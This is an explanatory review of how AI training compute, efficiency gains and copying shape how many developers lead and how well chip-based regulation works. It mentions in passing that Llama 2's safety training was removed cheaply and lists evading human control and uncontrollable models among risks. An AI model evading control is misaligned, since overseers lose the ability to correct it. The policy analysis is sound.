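# How the Compute Needs of Advanced AI Shape the Number of Leading Developers and the Reach of Regulation

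## What compute intensity means and why it matters for concentration and regulation

Compute intensity is the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability using the dominant method of building AI. Since about 2012, that method has been deep learning, in which engineers run very large amounts of data through a neural network and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it performs well. Training the most capable systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for months.

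Published scenarios of AI's future differ on whether leading capability will keep needing enormous, centralised training runs. In those that assume it will, few companies or states could afford to lead, and a government could keep track of them by tracking the chips. Others assume that better algorithms and cheap copying will put the same capability within reach of many, so controls on chips would miss most of the people who have it.

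### Training, inference and efficiency

The standard unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. It is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run. (Chip speed is in FLOP per second and the size of a training run is in FLOP, which causes some confusion.)

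Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume that a real training run achieves 30% of that peak and that a cloud provider charges about $5.60 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, ten thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $120 million. That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI trained the later GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more, according to Epoch AI.

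Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But serving millions of users takes a great many copies, and in total more compute goes into inference than into training. Google, for example, attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use to inference in each year from 2019 to 2021. Someone who obtains a finished model needs compute only for inference, and needs little of it to run a few copies.

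Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of capability, so a tenfold gain means one tenth of the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, applies the idea to both training and inference, which can improve at different speeds. It cites an estimate that training efficiency improves roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, but other estimates differ widely.

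### Effective compute

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both make a given capability less expensive, and it helps to keep them apart. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, does so with an identity:

Effective compute = spending × hardware performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the physical FLOP of the training run. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency gives the FLOP that an older method would have needed for the same result. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add.

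Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower spends $10 million, both at about the price per FLOP in the H100 example. Some years later, hardware provides twice as many FLOP per dollar and algorithms are five times as efficient.

| | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, at the start | $100 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
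| Follower, at the start | $10 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Follower, later | $10 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Leader, later, same budget | $100 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Leader, later, larger budget | $500 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 | 10²⁷ |

The follower can now train what only the leader could train before, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. But the leader has also advanced, which they call the performance effect, and is still ten times ahead on the same budget and fifty times ahead on the larger one. So a fall in the cost of a fixed capability does not by itself narrow the gap between leader and follower.

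The identity simplifies in ways that matter here. It treats the three terms as independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it accounts for (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run, chiefly the move to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. If that is right, the follower in the table would get less than the full fivefold gain, because its runs are smaller. The follower might also never learn the new methods. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Davidson's framework also leaves out data and assumes that progress comes from scaling up and improving the present approach, so it cannot account for a new approach that works on different principles.

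(Some economists use "effective compute" differently. For Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is the amount of research labour that AI systems supply when they run on a fixed stock of chips, which is a matter of inference compute. Here it always refers to training.)

### Being first and catching up

The table gives the cost of one training run, but being first costs more. A developer at the frontier doesn't know in advance which methods will work, so it also pays for experiments and for models it never releases. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it compared each company's reported compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models the company released about a quarter later. Converting those models' FLOP into dollars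 took several assumptions, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a follower who knows roughly what worked can presumably skip much of the exploration.

A follower can match an existing capability in three ways, and they differ a lot in price.

A latecomer can train its own model with newer methods and cheaper chips, as in the table. Two years after OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Comparisons over short periods are harder to interpret. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a naive reading of this pair would imply that algorithms improve 5¹²-fold a year. OpenAI was also hardly a latecomer. The gap probably has more to do with how much compute each company chose to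 use than with how much a latecomer needs.

A model can learn from another model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which someone has to train first. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind. Strict distillation uses the teacher's internal scores for each possible next word, which outsiders usually can't see. A looser version trains the student on text the teacher has written, as Microsoft did when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce training material for its small phi-4 model.

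A developer can also download an existing model's weights instead of training its own. When a company releases an open-weight model, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, others pay to run it but not to train it. Modifying the model is also cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2's chat version with $200 and one GPU. Stealing the weights avoids the cost of training too. Either way, the recipient gets only the model that was released or stolen, not the means to train the next one.

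Whether leading is expensive and whether copying is expensive are therefore separate matters, and three conditions follow from them:

- *Costly lead, costly copy.* Both reaching the frontier and matching it later need very large compute. Followers would have to train for themselves, at something near the leader's scale, because leaders guard their weights and outputs and efficiency gains are slow or secret.
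- *Costly lead, cheap copy.* Reaching the frontier needs very large compute, but matching it later does not, whether through better algorithms, distillation or open weights.
- *Cheap lead.* Even reaching the frontier needs only modest compute.

The last of these takes more than an efficient algorithm, because a rich developer can run the same algorithm on far more chips and will come out ahead as long as extra compute adds capability. For a developer with little compute to keep its lead, either extra compute must stop adding capability or the developer must keep its method secret. Extra compute does stop helping in narrow tasks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and there has been little to gain since. Some specialised scientific systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, reached the front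 of its field with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Different conditions can therefore hold in different fields at once, and the one that holds for general-purpose models today may not hold in five years.

### Why regulators turned to chips

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest argument for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips, data centres and training runs it depends on. They argue that four properties make compute easier to regulate than the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people).

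Compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs power contracts, cooling and permits. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. Published algorithms are the opposite, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a good measure of research talent. Its supply chain is concentrated. In early 2024 the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs.

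Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to, and enforce rules on those who do. Legislators have adopted part of the idea. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They also think that rules on the use of AI aren't enough on their own, because individual copies of a model run on little hardware and are very hard to find.

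They rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any, based on judgement rather than measurement. They acknowledge that looking only at deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important.

### What weakens when less compute is enough

They acknowledge that compute governance works better when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. If these conditions weaken, some of the four properties weaken more than others.

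As the compute needed for a given capability falls, regulators first lose the ability to detect training runs. The H100 run described earlier used ten thousand chips and, at the power draw Sastry and colleagues give, about 13 megawatts. A fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut that to two thousand chips and about 2.5 megawatts for the same result. Another tenfold gain would cut it to two hundred chips, which fit in an ordinary server room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that, to catch every run that could reach a given capability, inspectors must monitor either more and more compute over time or a great deal of it from the start.

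Excludability also weakens when training needs fewer chips. A regulator can feasibly deny someone a hundred thousand new chips, but mostly can't stop them from getting two hundred from the large installed base (the chips already in use) and the second-hand market. Chip controls are tolerable partly because they affect so few chips. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. If gaming hardware became good enough for dangerous training runs, a regulator would have to choose between missing those runs and controlling everybody's computers.

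Compute is as easy to quantify in chips and operations as before, but the total is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%, after additional training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. A distilled model's FLOP count usually leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model it learned from. Regulators also rely on the compute figures that developers report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

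Efficiency gains don't change the dominant positions of TSMC and ASML in the chip supply chain. But this concentration gives governments power only over new chips, and that power matters less if the chips people already own are good enough. Ansari thinks the concentration itself is also eroding as other countries build their own chip industries, which would further weaken governments' power.

How much compute intensity matters for regulation depends on what a rule is for. Sastry and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative capability. The compute needed for a fixed capability, such as GPT-4's, falls every year, so a rule meant to keep that capability from certain people gets harder to enforce. But the compute needed for the best model has been rising. As long as scaling keeps improving models, the best ones will come from a small number of developers, and a regulator can find those developers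 through their chips.

Evidence is therefore needed on two questions. The first is how many developers can lead, which depends on the cost of being first and on whether more compute continues to give an advantage. The second is which rules can reach those developers and the people who copy from them. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. If leading is expensive but copying is cheap, a government might know every leading developer and still not know who is running last year's best model.

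## Economic models of who gains when training becomes cheaper

The leader and follower in the worked example above both gained tenfold in effective compute and stayed as far apart as before. They are one case of a general model by Pilz and colleagues. The model is a curve, with spending on training compute along the horizontal axis and the performance of the resulting AI model up the vertical one. Hardware converts dollars into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. With i for investment in dollars, b for the compute budget in FLOP and p for performance:

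b = H(i) and p = A(b), so p = A(H(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do as a result, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but capabilities may appear abruptly.

The curve moves over time as chips and algorithms improve. The access effect is its shift to the left. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the curve's shift upwards. Because both effects come from the movement of one curve, they occur together except where the curve is flat. There, costs can fall without the leader gaining anything.

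### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues track the progress of three actors towards "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes a certain threshold. The large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary actor, perhaps a company that builds AI into its products, spends a fair amount but doesn't aim for the frontier. The compute-limited actor is an individual, an academic or a small collaborative project.

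At time 0, a large investor, a secondary actor and an individual are all unable to train a model with Capability X. As training becomes cheaper, the large investor can do so by time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By time 3, the large investor has a model well beyond X on the same budget it had at the start. All three can now train a model with Capability X, but they still rank in the same order of capability.

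This sequence depends on the simplifying assumptions that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits from each efficiency gain, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three. In reality, the leaders' spending has grown much faster than other actors', and leaders keep some of their methods secret and design their own chips. These factors all widen the gap, while open weights and theft narrow it.

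The main conclusion of Pilz and colleagues is that the largest investors will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as designing bioweapons, exploiting software vulnerabilities or evading human control, because these probably need high performance. More and more actors will be able to reproduce them later. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the time in between to require leaders to test their models and share what they find, and to control other things an attacker would need, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leaders could also use their better models for defence, by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This defence may fail where attack is much easier. For example, even a very good protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

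Pilz and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. A specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host might help someone make a weapon without needing much compute. A leader may also fail to notice what its model can do until the public is using it. And if a careful leader finds that a model is uncontrollable and doesn't deploy it, the cost of training keeps falling until a less careful developer can afford to train a similar one.

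### How long a follower takes

Pilz and colleagues' curves are illustrative and undated, but under their assumptions, one can derive the time a follower needs from the definition of effective compute.

Suppose the leader trains a model today with effective compute C. The follower has 1/r of the leader's compute, so it starts at C/r. If efficiency (hardware and algorithms together) grows by a factor g each year and the follower's budget stays constant, then after t years the follower has (C/r) × gᵗ. It matches the leader's old result when this equals C:

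gᵗ = r, so t = ln(r) / ln(g)

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lag is 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, 1.3 years if it grows sixfold and 0.6 years if it grows sixtyfold. The first two rates are plausible. Algorithms improve 2- to 6-fold a year by the earlier estimate, and Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware price performance about every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying these gives a g of roughly 3 to 8.5. Sixtyfold growth is far outside that range and would need something like a sudden breakthrough.

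Suppose Capability X costs $300 million to train at time 0, efficiency triples every year, and the three actors spend $100 million, $10 million and $100,000. They reach X after 1.0, 3.1 and 7.3 years. The individual has a thousandth of the large investor's budget but reaches X only about six years later, because the wait grows with the logarithm of r.

A growing budget shortens the wait. If the follower multiplies its spending by s each year, its effective compute grows by g × s, and the formula becomes t = ln(r) / (ln(g) + ln(s)). For a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute:

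| Efficiency gain per year | Constant budget | Budget doubles each year | Budget triples each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

These are the times to match a model that the leader finished at the start, but the leader keeps improving. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of competition between AI developers, cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about threefold a year over 15 years. If the leader keeps that up while efficiency also triples each year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. A follower on a constant budget grows threefold, so it needs two years to match one year of the leader's growth. It matches the leader's year-0 model after 2.1 years, the year-1 model after 4.1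 years and the year-2 model after 6.1 years. Its lag therefore grows from 2.1 years for the first model to 4.1 years for the third, even though it eventually matches each one. A follower that also triples its spending each year stays one year behind.

Secrecy makes the follower take longer to catch up. If it gets every efficiency gain d years late, it catches up d years later. If it never learns the new algorithms, it can rely only on cheaper chips, and with a tenth of the leader's compute it needs about 6.6 years to catch up.

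### How many actors can reach a capability

The number of actors depends on how many budgets of each size there are. Suppose that the number of actors able to spend at least x dollars on a training run follows a power law, as the sizes of cities and fortunes roughly do:

N(x) = K × x⁻ᵃ

K is a constant, and the exponent a describes how quickly the numbers thin out as budgets get larger. If an efficiency gain of g cuts the cost of a capability from x to x/g, the number of actors who can afford it becomes

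N(x/g) = K × x⁻ᵃ × gᵃ = N(x) × gᵃ

So the gain multiplies the number of actors by g to the power a. Suppose five actors can spend $100 million on a run and a = 1, so ten times as many can spend a tenth as much. After two years of threefold annual gains, a capability that cost $100 million costs about $11 million, and 45 actors can afford it. The value of a is arbitrary here, and the result is sensitive to it. With a = 0.5 there would be 15 actors, and with a = 1.5, 135.

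The calculation assumes that one power law holds from $11 million to $100 million, that budgets stay constant, that everyone knows the new methods, and that money is the only obstacle. It gives the number who could train such a model, but many of them will have no reason to, and they may also lack the engineers.

The same efficiency gain adds no leaders if a leader is anyone with at least a third of the largest budget, because it multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. If the price of a frontier run rises faster than most budgets, the number of leaders falls. With a = 1, if the frontier price triples each year while other budgets double, the number able to pay shrinks by a third each year, from five actors to about two after two years. Over the same two years, the number able to reach the original capability grows from five to 180, because both budgets and efficiency have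 grown. Claims that AI is concentrating and claims that it is spreading could both describe this case.

### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

A developer that can afford a training run may still not find it worth paying for. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's study, addresses this issue. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Training is a fixed cost, the same whether the model answers one question or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and each further answer costs very little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the model serves more people, which economists call economies of scale. One model can also serve many industries with minor changes, which they call economies of scope.

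An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends that way. They note that a single producer would minimize costs, since several firms training large models for the same tasks duplicate the expense, but would also have a great deal of market power. Scarce chips and engineers and growing secrecy about methods also keep newcomers out. Behind the frontier, where models need less compute and less of the rare expertise, they expected intense competition.

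When Korinek and Vipra first wrote their paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By September 2024, when they were revising it, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare the answers of two models. The top model would win only about 52% of comparisons with the second. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs, which is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, where sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until no profit is left. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three best models. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

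They still see a pull towards monopoly. Since the investment needed for a state-of-the-art model keeps growing, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. The market is growing too, and they think it's unclear whether it or the required investment will grow faster.

If customers pay developers a total of M a year above running costs, and each developer has to spend F a year to stay at the frontier, at most M/F developers can break even. If M is $20 billion and F is $4 billion, at most five can break even. If M then doubles and F triples, the limit falls to three. F is what leaders have to spend to keep up with one another, and they can spend any savings from more efficient training on a larger run, so efficiency lowers F only if they stop competing on capability.

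Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip toward one or a few firms. Many digital platforms competed at a loss for years before one or a few survivors took over. AI has weaker network effects than social networks, since a ChatGPT user gains little when others join, but people are slow to switch products. AI also has a feedback loop, because a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next one faster. In the formula, the leader then has a higher g than the follower, so the gap widens even if their budgets are equal.

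Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the fixed costs look large only because people compare them with the wrong thing. They give a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, compared with OpenAI inference costs that may be around $5 billion and expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. On those figures, training isn't prohibitively expensive. But the $1 billion covers only the final training run, which Epoch AI estimates is a minority of R&D compute spending. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge frontier companies' large losses and attribute them mainly to investment in research and growth. A company that has to keep making that investment to stay at the frontier should count it as a fixed cost.

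Goldstein and Salib's more important objection is that being a fast follower is cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024. V3 was much better than the original GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. Some commentators object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and argue that if the cost of laying railway track fell at that rate, the owner of the first line wouldn't keep its monopoly for long.

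If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, g is about 2.8, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.2 years to catch up. Goldstein and Salib claim that matching the best model is cheap six months later. With that efficiency gain alone, a follower would need about 60% of the leader's compute to match it in six months. If followers do catch up that quickly and cheaply, something else must be helping them, such as distillation or the leader's inefficient use of compute.

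Alternatively, the follower's model may not be quite as good as the leader's. Goldstein and Salib point out that capability grows as a power law of compute, and that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes three, performance is proportional to compute to the power 0.1, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches 79% of the leader's measured performance at any given moment. Whether that is close enough depends on the customer, since the missing 21% may include a capability the customer needs.

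The two sides hold similar views on network effects. Goldstein and Salib argue that since late 2024 developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and training reinforces what worked. Engineers build those environments, so a large user base matters less.

They are also closer to Vipra and Korinek on the number of leaders than their title suggests. They accept that only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI operate at the frontier. They argue, however, that leading doesn't bring lasting power to charge high prices, because a developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. This is compatible with Vipra and Korinek's prediction of a few leaders with a crowded field behind them. For a regulator who wants to know how many companies to watch, it doesn't matter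 much whether those companies are profitable.

### When cheaper training spreads leadership

Falling training costs let followers catch up with the leader when extra compute barely improves performance. If the leader has reached a task's performance ceiling, further efficiency gains don't improve its results on that task, and a follower with a tenth of the compute reaches the same ceiling ln(10)/ln(g) years later, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The ceiling may be practical. For example, a voice-controlled application that recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from a model that is better at rare words. Technical ceilings are harder to find. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found one only in a toy experiment and suggested that most applications were still far from theirs. Steeply diminishing returns, such as the power law in Goldstein and Salib's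 argument, have a similar effect without a ceiling.

Even if model performance reaches a ceiling, the early leader may keep its customers. Google has built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so switching to a rival is inconvenient even if the rival's model is just as good. A leader can also run many more copies of its model than a follower.

Whether the curve flattens doesn't matter for uses that need only a fixed capability. A company that wants a competent customer-service assistant doesn't need the best model, and neither does someone who wants help with a particular pathogen. The number of actors who can obtain a fixed capability grows by gᵃ regardless of what the leading developers do.

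If more compute keeps improving models, the leading developers stay ahead when training becomes cheaper. In areas such as algorithmic trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slightly better model can bring most of the reward. Capability thresholds also favour the largest investors. Language models trained with little compute struggle to write coherent sentences, but above some level of compute they can power a chatbot. When an efficiency gain first makes such a capability possible, probably only the largest investors can use it, and they face little competition until costs fall further.

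Secret methods can keep the leader ahead even without a larger budget, because they shift only the leader's curve. By the time Pilz and colleagues wrote, new methods spread mainly when employees changed jobs. Leaks and independent rediscovery would also end the advantage, but the formula can't predict when.

### What the models can't settle without data

The models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower waits over two years if g is 3 and seven months if g is 60, and a government would prepare very differently for each. The formula also depends on r, but few developers disclose their compute. It assumes that g is the same for every developer, which is wrong if small runs benefit less from new methods.

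Counting the actors requires data on how budgets are actually distributed, instead of an assumed exponent. Announced budgets might not be enough, because a company that has never trained a large model might find the money if it saw a reason to.

Market data can be ambiguous too. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), an OECD price index for language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Competition would produce that fall, but so would cheaper computation in a market with only a few firms. The fall also doesn't show that using AI has become cheaper overall, because agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) use far more tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, on each task. Market concentration is also hard to interpret. According to the economic literature summarized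 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, high concentration can mean that efficient firms have won customers, and economists have to judge market power one market at a time.

In 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear technological leader. In their version a year later, they described one with five close rivals at the top. Training was expensive and running the model was cheap in both versions, which shows that the cost structure determines little by itself.

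## Measurements of how fast training efficiency improves

How long a follower has to wait depends mostly on how fast training gets cheaper, and algorithmic improvement is the least certain part of that. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

Both ends of that range could be roughly right. The threefold figure is an estimate of how fast pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, improved across the field between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure is an estimate of how fast the cost of matching an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025.

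### How researchers measure it

Most researchers use published results to compile models' release dates, benchmark scores and estimated training compute. They then either choose a fixed score and track the least compute used to reach it over time, or fit an equation that predicts the score from compute and release date. Good data are scarce because leading companies rarely disclose their compute and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

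Training models with old and new methods side by side avoids this problem. The researcher uses each method to train models of several sizes on the same data, plots error against compute, and reads off how much more compute the old method needs to reach the same error. In an ablation, the researcher removes one innovation at a time from a modern method and measures how much worse the results get. Few academics can afford either experiment near the scale of commercial models.

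*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an early estimate by Hernandez and Brown, who found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

### Curves fitted to published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections to fit scaling laws (curves that relate a model's error to its size and training data) that allow for progress over time. It estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so training efficiency rose roughly threefold a year (1.8- to 5.3-fold). The paper concludes that growth in compute still contributed more to better performance than algorithms did.

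The 2024 paper's fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this could make the estimated rate too high or too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review written by one of the paper's authors, says that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower and calls the objection potentially devastating. With updated data, the confidence interval for the efficiency improvement is 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

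Ho and a partly different team tried again in December 2025 with newer models, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Because no single benchmark lasts long enough, they combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

k is how much capability C rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need exp(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same C. To estimate k, the team needed models that differ only in size, and had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168),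 or about six, each year.

The result therefore depends heavily on twelve models. With the k from Llama 2 alone, the rate is fourfold, and with the k from Llama 3.1 alone it is twentyfold. If k is low, compute has little effect, so the equation attributes more of the progress to algorithms. The team doubts the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and the team's overall range is 1- to 50-fold. When the team tracked the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the rate rose to ninefold.

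### Matching an existing model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls after a model first reaches it. Its author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how governments could restrain AI. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at that time an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI. For each score threshold, he drew a line through the models that successively set the record for least compute. The median line shows a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. When he weighted the lines by his own judgement of their reliability, the mean was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

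The individual trend lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band with perhaps a tenth of the compute, too large a difference to come from a week of algorithmic progress. The method also selects the run that used the least compute at each score, so if an estimate of one model's compute is much too low, that model sets the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold because of a couple of such errors.

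One commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their quality, were driving the result. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimates progress, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models do some of their work when they answer, which doesn't count as training compute. These seem to me good reasons to read the figures as upper estimates. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Scher and the commenter made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model, and the commenter's forecast implied about 13-fold.

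Scher also compared two of Alibaba's open-weight models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B. The two performed about equally before post-training (the later phases that turn a text predictor into an assistant), and the smaller model was clearly better afterwards. But it costs more to run because it generates many more tokens per answer.

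Followers can improve faster than the frontier because they can train on the leader's outputs and know that the result is possible. Ho's team excluded models it knew to be distilled, to isolate what the final training run contributes. Scher kept them because a real follower will use whatever models exist. Scher's choice is better for judging who can copy a capability, but it would be misleading for measuring how much a leader gains from better algorithms.

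*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides data that can be used to derive both slow and fast rates of improvement. It analyzes the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression attributes the differences in score to compute, release date, developer and the individual model.

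The release-date effect is the progress that all developers share. Matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute, an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year. But the compute used by the smallest run that reached a fixed low score fell faster over the two and a half years of data. It fell 50-fold among the ten major developers, or at least 5-fold a year, and close to 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers, or at least 35-fold a year.

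The regression averages over all developers, while the smallest run reflects the most efficient developer's most efficient model. Efficiency varies widely between developers. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's figure is probably partly due to distillation of the kind it used for phi-4.

At the frontier, by contrast, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to rapidly growing compute are likely to fall behind. However, their sample ends soon after reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities have since improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

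| Estimate | What it tracks | Rate per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8- to 5.3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute for a fixed capability, from the trend among the most capable models | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
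| Epoch AI | Best guess from all the evidence, including post-training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Scher | Smallest run that matches an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold |

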